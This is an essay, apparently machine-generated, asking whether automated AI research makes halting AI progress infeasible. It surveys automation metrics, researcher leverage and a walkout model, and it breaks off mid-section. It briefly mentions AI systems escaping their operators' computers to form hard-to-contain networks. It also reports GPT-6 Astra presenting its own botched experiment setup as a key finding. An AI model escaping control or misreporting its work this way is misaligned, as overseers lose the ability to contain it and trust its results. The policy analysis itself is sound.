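# Automated AI research as a point after which AI progress can no longer be halted

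## The claim and the terms it rests on

AI research automation means using AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI. Frontier AI companies already give a good deal of this work to their own models and are trying to give them more. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor with little or no human involvement.

Some people who study automated AI research think it sets a deadline for halting AI progress. They argue that as long as humans do most of the research, governments or companies could stop progress by stopping the human researchers. Once AI systems do most of it, stopping the humans achieves little, and it may be too late to stop progress in any other way. In this argument, a halt means stopping the development of more capable frontier AI, including the research behind it. Slowing that development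 or withdrawing one product does not count. The line is the level of automation after which, if the argument is right, a halt is no longer feasible.

The claim has four steps:

1. The effective brake on AI progress moves from researchers to compute, meaning the chips and machine time that go into training AI models, running them and carrying out experiments.
2. Progress speeds up.
3. Progress becomes harder to observe.
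4. Therefore a halt becomes infeasible.

The "therefore" is the weak point, because having to control chips instead of people does not by itself make a halt harder and might make one easier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base much of a draft treaty on the fact that frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. So the conclusion also needs the premise that nobody will have working controls on compute by the time AI systems take over the research. Faster and less visible progress leaves less time to build those controls and gives less warning, which makes the premise more likely but does not prove it.

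The oldest part of the argument is the feedback loop behind the speed-up, which the early computer scientist I. J. Good described in the 1960s. He argued that a machine smarter than any human would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a better machine, which would in turn design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and predicted that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

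### What AI research consists of

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research between two jobs that most frontier companies have. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it doesn't crash, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. In practice the two jobs overlap.

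Most AI research is routine. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter essay, describes the usual cycle. People take a system that works well, scale up some part of it, such as the data or compute, see what breaks, find an engineering fix, and scale up again. Ideas on the order of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. AI systems could therefore take over most AI research without being especially original. Clark bets that relatively uncreative systems could still improve themselves, though more slowly than inventive ones.

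AI research needs compute at nearly every stage. Once a researcher has picked a question and someone has written the code, testing the idea takes chips, and testing it at a larger scale takes more. Ideas that pass these tests go into a large training run, which produces a new frontier model and can last three months or more. Then people judge the result and choose the next question. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a company that uses them has to divide its compute among training new models, running experiments and running the AI systems that think up the experiments.

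Much of this happens out of public view through internal deployment, which is a company's use of an AI model in its own work, often before or without public release. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using new models this way. Many writers in this debate use a model's time horizon to gauge how much work it can do alone. The time horizon is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The evaluation group METR publishes the standard estimates. Clark points out that many tasks in AI research, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, would take a person only a few hours. A model with a fairly modest time horizon can therefore cover a lot of the daily work, though at a 50% success rate someone still has to catch the failures.

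### Who has argued for which step

No single text seems to set out all four steps. The steps come from different authors, only some of whom want a halt.

AI progress could be easier to halt while it depends on human researchers. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted bans some kinds of AI research as well as large training runs, and they think the research ban is enforceable partly because so few people have the skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Intelligence agencies can watch a group that size, inspectors can interview its members, and some of them may blow the whistle. Automated researchers could not be policed this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that once artificial researchers are as capable as human ones, a company can raise research output by adding compute, which is much quicker and cheaper than training people for years. The added compute supplies only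 the thinking, and artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark go further in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), writing that under full recursive self-improvement, the pace of AI development depends entirely on the availability of compute, or on how fast AI systems discover efficiencies in training and running models. If automated researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, a fixed limit on chips will slow progress less and less. Favaro and Clark are describing what sets the pace, so the idea that only control of compute could stop progress is an inference from their account.

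The speed-up has the largest literature, most of it about software progress, which means gains from better algorithms, data and methods with the quantity of chips held fixed. Software matters most in the near term because a company can immediately use an improved model to help develop the next one, whereas new chips need factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define Good's phrase more exactly as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that some analysts consider systems able to handle the whole research cycle a "critical threshold", because they would set off a runaway loop.

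Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Better software gives a company more or better automated researchers, while new ideas get harder to find. Researchers compare these effects using the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, where λ measures how much more research labour speeds up progress and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research accelerates, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows. This simple model ignores shortages of compute and data, so an *r* above 1 would not guarantee an explosion. The experts at Toner's workshop disagreed on whether automation would make progress accelerate or plateau.

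"Harder to observe" covers two problems. One is that outsiders may not see what a company is doing. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which an enormous acceleration happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Chan and colleagues add that existing reporting laws either cover internal research use poorly or don't specify what companies should report. The other problem is that even insiders may lose track, because automated research would probably produce less that humans can read and leave them less time to read it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) warns that progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that runaway progress would be harder to extrapolate, and so harder to prepare for.

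The conclusion, that a halt becomes infeasible, has the fewest defenders. Scher and colleagues come closest to the full argument when they briefly explain why the world shouldn't wait to pause. They argue that an AI system that can substantially automate AI development could find more efficient algorithms that would make up for restrictions on hardware. A halt after that point would therefore have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which is more invasive. Chips would also have spread further by then, and governments might have built secret facilities. This covers most of the four-step claim, including speed and secrecy. But Scher and colleagues conclude only that waiting makes a halt harder and less reliable, not that a particular level of automation makes it infeasible.

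Chan and colleagues end on a similar note: once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". The "may" is theirs, and they also recommend developing ways to constrain an explosion, including options to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Clark writes of crossing "a Rubicon", but the passage is about how hard the future would be to forecast, and does not say that nobody could stop. (Clark is also among the authors of the Chan paper, so these three works are not fully independent of one another.)

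Michael Dickens (2026) makes a more everyday version of the argument in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. If AI research once took a team of PhDs and now takes one person in a garage with the latest model, a pause is harder to enforce because secret research is harder to catch. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute becomes the limit on progress, because the more progress depends on huge quantities of chips, the less anyone can do in a garage. Both could be true only if algorithms became efficient enough that a small stock of chips was dangerous.

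Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has most flatly called a halt infeasible, but his argument doesn't rely on automation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. All three would apply just as well if humans still did all the research. They are also mostly reasons not to want a halt, and only the worry about rival states bears much on whether one could work.

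### Three meanings of "infeasible"

People who call a halt infeasible can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

People who make this claim might mean that no agreement or effort could physically bring about a halt. This is hard to defend while frontier AI depends on large data centres, which stop when someone cuts the power. It could become true later. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could escape their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. Scher and colleagues worry that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be enough to build dangerous AI, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers. Automated research alone would not be enough to cause either development.

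They might instead mean that a halt is possible but that nobody will choose it. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but say that the political will does not exist. Automation could make this worse, since Dickens expects the money at stake to grow as AI approaches human level. But some of the pressure has little to do with automation. *Stop AI Now* argues that stopping gets harder every day partly because AI companies keep getting richer. Political will could also grow. Dickens thinks job losses might turn the public against AI strongly enough to outweigh the economic incentive, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that political and social barriers could stop even a self-sustaining acceleration.

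Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Dean Ball signed a public letter calling for it, and writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories Ball knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than today's. Someone can support pacing whether or not they think a halt is achievable, so support for pacing is poor evidence about whether a halt is feasible.

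The remaining meaning is that existing institutions could not carry out a halt. Governments might want one and the chips might be controllable in principle, but no one has the inspectors, monitoring technology, legal powers or trust between rivals to do it in time. From here on, "infeasible" without a qualifier has this meaning, because automation would make the most difference here and evidence can do the most to settle the question. Favaro and Clark describe the problem this way. They don't rule out a verified pause in principle, and they cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a case where states learned to check on each other. But they don't expect AI to allow the decades that such regimes took to build, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

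On this reading, the claim depends on how long it would take to build working controls on compute and how long remains before AI systems do most of the research. Neither length of time is fixed. Starting on the controls early would help even if automation arrived on schedule, and if the controls were already in place by then, a halt could still be possible afterward.

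## How much AI research AI systems now do

The time left to build controls on compute depends partly on how much AI research AI systems already do. They do far more of some tasks than of others, so one number can't describe their share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has split the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The ratings are Epoch's own judgment, and it presents the list as a first attempt.

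Most of the detailed measurements come from Anthropic and concern its own staff and its model, Claude. Other companies have been vaguer, describing how widely their staff use AI but not how much of the work it does. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google as saying that its staff use AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

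### Writing code

AI systems do a larger share of the coding than of other AI research work. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. It was over 90% for September 2026, according to an Infobae report on Anthropic's securities filing.

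Some of that last rise may come from a difference in what people counted. Anthropic's leaders were already saying "90% or more" when the measured figure was 80%, because they included scripts and experimental code that never reach production. The 80% figure is also conservative, because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and the remaining 20% includes code that other software generated automatically.

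Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed before the 2026 models came out that the real gain from AI writing 90% of code would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth very little. A 90% share would mean ten times the output if engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added nine lines for each of theirs.

Anthropic's later figures partly support the reasoning, though not the exact guess. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Infobae reported that the multiple was over 45 by the third quarter. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models were by then improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Code output and model progress are different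 measures with different baselines, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the extra code does little to speed up progress.

Some of the extra code is useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Presumably no one would have spent that long on it, so the company gained a more reliable product but did not save four years of labour.

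Anthropic tracks how often Claude Code completes a user's task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude scores the outcomes, and the rate can shift if users bring different kinds of work. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

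AI systems can debug some difficult problems quickly but fail at others. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

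### How long a task AI can finish

METR introduced its time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. One of the harder tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. This takes human programmers about eight hours.

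GPT-2, from 2019, could manage tasks that take a person about two seconds. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. METR put the next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and said this was about the most its existing tasks could measure.

METR then built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, or more than three working days for a skilled person. They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

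A model with a 27-hour horizon would still fail about half of three-day jobs, so a company could not hand over any such job and count on success. (The trend looks much the same at an 80% success rate, but the tasks are shorter.) The 27-hour tasks also have answers that a grader can check, whereas much research doesn't. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but a time horizon is difficult to measure when people disagree about whether the work succeeded. On the other hand, the figure covers only public models, and companies use stronger ones internally.

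### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes an index meant to measure how much of the company's AI research, across the whole process, is done by AI. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, according to this index.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was.

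The levels come from Epoch AI and run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. In between, AI assists, then collaborates, then leads. It leads at AL4, which means it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person only supervises. Claude "led" 26% of the work in this sense and collaborated or did more in over 90%. None of the work reached AL5.

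Under the AL4 definition, a task counts as led by Claude even if a person chooses the direction, writes a short prompt and looks over the result. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the move from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, but the definition doesn't require this.

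IT之家 puts the starting share at less than 1% in February 2026, while Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. By either account, the share rose to a quarter in about half a year.

That rise may look more sudden than the underlying change was. The index counts a task as led by Claude only once it passes a threshold. If many tasks were already just below it, a modestly better model, or staff slightly more willing to let Claude work alone, could push many of them over at once. This matters for forecasts such as the one by the writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year, and he notes that other methods give similar dates. But the tasks that pass the threshold first are probably the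 easy ones, and the index doesn't measure how hard the last ones will be.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raises a more basic problem with any "fraction of work done by AIs", which is that AI changes what work a company does. If Claude makes data cleaning almost free, the company will do more of it, so Claude's share of the work will rise even if people do exactly as much as before.

OpenAI has stated its goals as job titles instead of percentages. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the full researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own. So the intern is more limited, and speeds up human researchers by doing work they assign. OpenAI could reach that milestone while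 people still chose every project and checked every result. An outsider would also find it hard to dispute a claim that OpenAI had reached it, since interns vary a lot and there is no agreed test for being one.

### Running experiments

Anthropic runs the same small experimental test on each new Claude model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code do the same training as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats.

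In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

The 52-fold figure is not a speed-up in training real models, and Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has. Comparing models on the same code is more informative, and shows a very large improvement. The comparison with people is weaker because it stops at one working day. A person with a month might get well past a fourfold speed-up, though a model can do the work on demand.

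The most impressive experimental result is a project that Claude agents ran from start to finish, published in April 2026. The problem came from AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. The score runs from a floor to a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The result is the fraction of the gap that a method closes:

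(score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who worked for roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and tried again.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times what the two people worked in their week, and used about $18,000 of compute, or around $22 an hour. A company might well prefer the agents at that price, but the result doesn't show that an agent does better research per hour.

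A bigger concern is that the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. With a clear score to aim at, agents can try many methods and keep those that score well, some of which will work only in the setting where the agents found them. Methods often fail to transfer in human research too, but the 97% still measures success only on the problem as set, and people care about success with the larger models.

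On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Chan and colleagues also cite an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally set a lower bar than the main conference, so this shows that an AI system can carry out the whole research process, but not that it can produce important work.

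### Choosing what to do

Anthropic says the large remaining gap is in judgment about goals: which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. People in the field often call this "research taste". It is harder to test than coding, and the three main attempts to test it have produced quite different results.

Anthropic tested models on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did so 51% of the time,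 and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic notes that the researchers had chosen badly at these moments. It also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. As a rough calculation, if *w* is the share of a researcher's decisions that resemble the first set, Mythos Preview wins 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) of the time overall, which exceeds one half only when *w* is above about 68%. It would therefore choose better than researchers overall only if they chose badly in more than two thirds of their decisions, which seems unlikely at a frontier company.

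The judging may also favour the model, because the person had already followed their choice through, dead ends included, while the model's suggestion only had to sound good and was never tried.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compares models with human experts more cleanly because it separates choosing experiments from programming skill. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert decides which experiments to run and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent carries out the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

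*TasteVal* is much stronger evidence than the next-step study, because nobody selected moments when humans did poorly and it compares AI with the best expert attempt rather than the average one. But it has only eight tasks, and it gives the model the question to investigate. It therefore tests whether AI can investigate a question efficiently, which is a large part of research taste, but not whether AI can decide which questions are worth investigating.

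In the October 2026 round of Epoch AI's test of its own jobs, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the output with the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, so 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

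Epoch warns against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation. The models may have picked up the easier points, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher can make the same mistake, but a good one would be suspicious of such a result and check the setup.

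*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met Epoch's staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for some caution about all measurements in which Claude grades Claude.

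AI beat the best of 24 experts on *TasteVal* but failed every task at Epoch, probably because the two tests measure different things. *TasteVal* rewards reaching an answer with little compute. Epoch requires a finished piece of work that it would be willing to put its name to, and one serious flaw is enough to fail it. Epoch's work also involves more writing and design than a typical experiment at Anthropic, because Epoch studies AI trends and doesn't train frontier models. But its all-or-nothing standard suits the question of automation, because a person who has to find and fix the flaws is still doing part of the job.

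The standard can also hide progress until quite late. The finding that no model passed any task excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Companies measuring themselves

Anthropic collected most of these figures, about its own product, and often used that product as the judge. Claude rated the 26%, the coding sessions and the next-step choices. A company that sells AI to programmers and is raising money from investors gains from the impression that its model does most of its work. The over-90% code figure comes from a filing for prospective shareholders. (Companies can get into legal trouble for false statements in such filings, so this cuts both ways.)

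Staff estimates of their own productivity are probably the weakest evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still calls large gains plausible for a significant fraction of its technical staff.

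METR had made similar complaints about an earlier staff survey on what Claude could do, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also thought the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, so the report may have underestimated the consequences of Claude's abilities.

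Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for credible measurements of how much AI helps inside Anthropic, which it considers hard but doable. It also disputes Anthropic's estimate that AI would have to help roughly ten times more than it did to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough to double it.

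Anthropic's marketing gives it a reason to overstate how much of its research is automated, but its safety policy gives it a reason to understate this, because the policy attaches consequences to rapid automation. The outside check so far suggests that the incentive to understate deserves at least as much attention. METR investigated with access to internal data and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold when it wrote the August report.

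METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's account of that evidence, though this is still better than relying on Anthropic's. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor key figures like the 26%.

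### What people still do

People still decide what to work on. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The sample covers Claude Code users in general, few of whom do AI research, but the same split appears inside Anthropic. One employee said that humans have the ideas and models carry them out and test them about ten times faster than before.

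People also judge the results. They decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, whether a method that works on a small model is worth trying on a big one, and when to drop a line of work. Part of their job is to catch errors like GPT-6 Astra's botched pilot experiment.

Review is the human job under the most strain. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are merged. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Software also does most of the checking of what agents do. According to IT之家, software at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week for a closer look, and around 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

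## How the brake moves from researchers to computing power

People still choose projects and judge results at AI companies. As long as a company can't build its next model without these people, they are a brake on AI progress, because they could stop working or a government could ban their work. Automation weakens this brake and strengthens another, control of computing power. How much it weakens the human brake depends mostly on whether AI systems could take over the remaining human work if people stopped, and much less on the share of the work AI systems already do.

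### What researchers can do today

A researcher who objects to a project can refuse to work on it, resign, tell a journalist, or quietly work slowly. Each of these hurts a company more when the researcher is hard to replace, as the best ones now are. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of people whom rival companies keep poaching from one another with enormous pay and promises of compute. In July 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

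Those moves also show why resigning hardly slows AI progress as a whole. A researcher who goes from Google to Anthropic slows one company but speeds up the other. Brookings adds that company leaders control the budgets for training runs, and that other people, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign.

Google employees' best-known victory concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google signed the contract in September 2017 and, according to The Intercept (2018), tried to conceal it by going through a contractor. The contract became public in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, Fortune (2018) reported, and nearly a dozen resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract, although it had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

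By leaking, petitioning and resigning, Google's staff ended the company's involvement in Maven. After the controversy, Google also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms, though it dropped that pledge in February 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019. The Pentagon then carried on with Palantir, which took over the contract, according to Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

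In 2026 the same tactics failed at the same company. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later about a thousand, signed a letter against the deal, but Google went ahead. Nolan interviewed current and former staff who think they have lost leverage. One who had resigned over Maven blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, and said Google had made organising harder by closing internal mailing lists and an internal social network after 2018. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, said that AI-driven cuts in headcount had also made it harder to push back. Google could also point to OpenAI, xAI and others that had accepted similar terms. Most of these causes have little to do with AI systems doing research, so the comparison between 2018 and 2026 is weak evidence about research automation, though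 it suggests that researchers can lose their leverage even if their work isn't automated.

OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in November 2023, and used it to bring back their chief executive. The board fired Sam Altman on a Friday, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman would lead a new research team there (Gordon, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, 2023). By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reversed the decision and resigned (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Altman was back by Wednesday, with a new board that kept only one of the old directors.

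The threat worked because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff and because Microsoft had the chips to put them back to work immediately. The Reuters account in KSL's *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO after his tumultuous ouster* describes this computing power, along with OpenAI's scientists, as the key asset behind the company's technology. It also quotes an analyst who expected Altman's return to make OpenAI bolder and possibly less averse to risk. Researchers use their leverage for whatever most of them want, so it doesn't always slow AI down. In 2023, they wanted to carry on under Altman.

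Staff at Google DeepMind in London have come closer to planning a brake on research itself. They are about to vote on a union that would negotiate for about 1,200 people. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the organisers want a right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Supporters have also considered "research strikes". According to Lovely, strikers would keep making minor updates to avoid managers' notice, but would hold back work likely to improve Gemini significantly. This would directly slow the development of a frontier model. But the organisers object to military and surveillance uses, not to AI progress. Lovely wants AI workers to use their power, but doesn't expect them to be able to get their employers to give up automating research, because the companies want that most.

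No group of researchers has yet tried to halt frontier AI by refusing to work, so nobody knows how effective that would be. Researchers at several companies would probably have to stop at the same time and not take jobs with competitors.

### What automation takes away

AI systems that do research don't resign over a contract or leave for a competitor that pays more, and a company that needs more of them can run more copies. Frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

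The computing power OpenAI has for running models can generate about 10^13 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives their estimate of 20 million researchers. They allow for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

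This assumes that OpenAI would use all of that compute for research, when much of it now presumably serves customers. It also doesn't measure how much useful work 20 million researchers could do at once, since they would duplicate one another's work and wait for chips to run their experiments. But the exact figure matters little for the human researchers' leverage. If a company has 4,000 human researchers and 2 million automated ones that can do everything the humans do, it would lose about 0.1% of its research labour if half the humans walked out.

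Automation would also weaken researchers' leverage by reducing what they know. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human researchers who do less of the hands-on work could lose their detailed understanding of the systems. They raise this as a problem for oversight, but people who no longer know how the code works also have less expertise to withhold and less to tell a journalist or an inspector.

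Axios reports that some AI researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems automate more of their work, which gives them a reason to take the money now. Lovely sees the expected loss as a reason to use that power before companies can replace their most expensive workers with chips.

### A walkout in numbers

A simple formula shows when a walkout would still matter. Let *R* be research output, *L* research labour and *C* the compute available for experiments:

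*R* = *L*^0.5 × *C*^0.5

The exponents are illustrative. With these values, doubling either labour or compute raises output by about 41%, and doubling both doubles it. Nobody has measured the true values well, but *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a rough check. It compares two imaginary companies with the same total compute, one with 4,000 researchers for a year and the other with 800 for a week, and guesses that the larger would match the smaller one's progress in a tenth of a year or less. The smaller company has about 250 times less labour, so a tenfold difference in progress implies a labour exponent of about 0.4. (The true figure would be a bit lower if some of the gap came from the smaller company's lack of outstanding researchers.) This estimate rests on a guess about imaginary companies, but it is fairly close to 0.5.

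Suppose half the human researchers walk out and the company's compute stays the same. If people do all the research, labour falls by half. With a labour exponent of 0.5, output falls by 29%, since 0.5^0.5 is about 0.71. The loss would be 19% with an exponent of 0.3 and 38% with 0.7.

Once AI systems do part of the work, the result depends on how human labour *H* and AI labour *A* combine. There are three useful cases:

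- AI systems supply 99% of the labour and can replace people fully. Total labour is *H* + *A*, so losing half the people removes only 0.5% of it, and output falls by about 0.25%.
- A tenth of the work still needs people, and *L* = *H*^0.1 × *A*^0.9. Extra AI labour can partly make up for missing people but can't do without them altogether. Output falls by about 3.4%.
- AI and human work are strict complements, meaning that each piece of AI work needs a fixed amount of human work to be of any use. If people have no time to spare, losing half of them makes half the AI labour useless, and output falls by 29% again.

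The differences grow with the size of the walkout:

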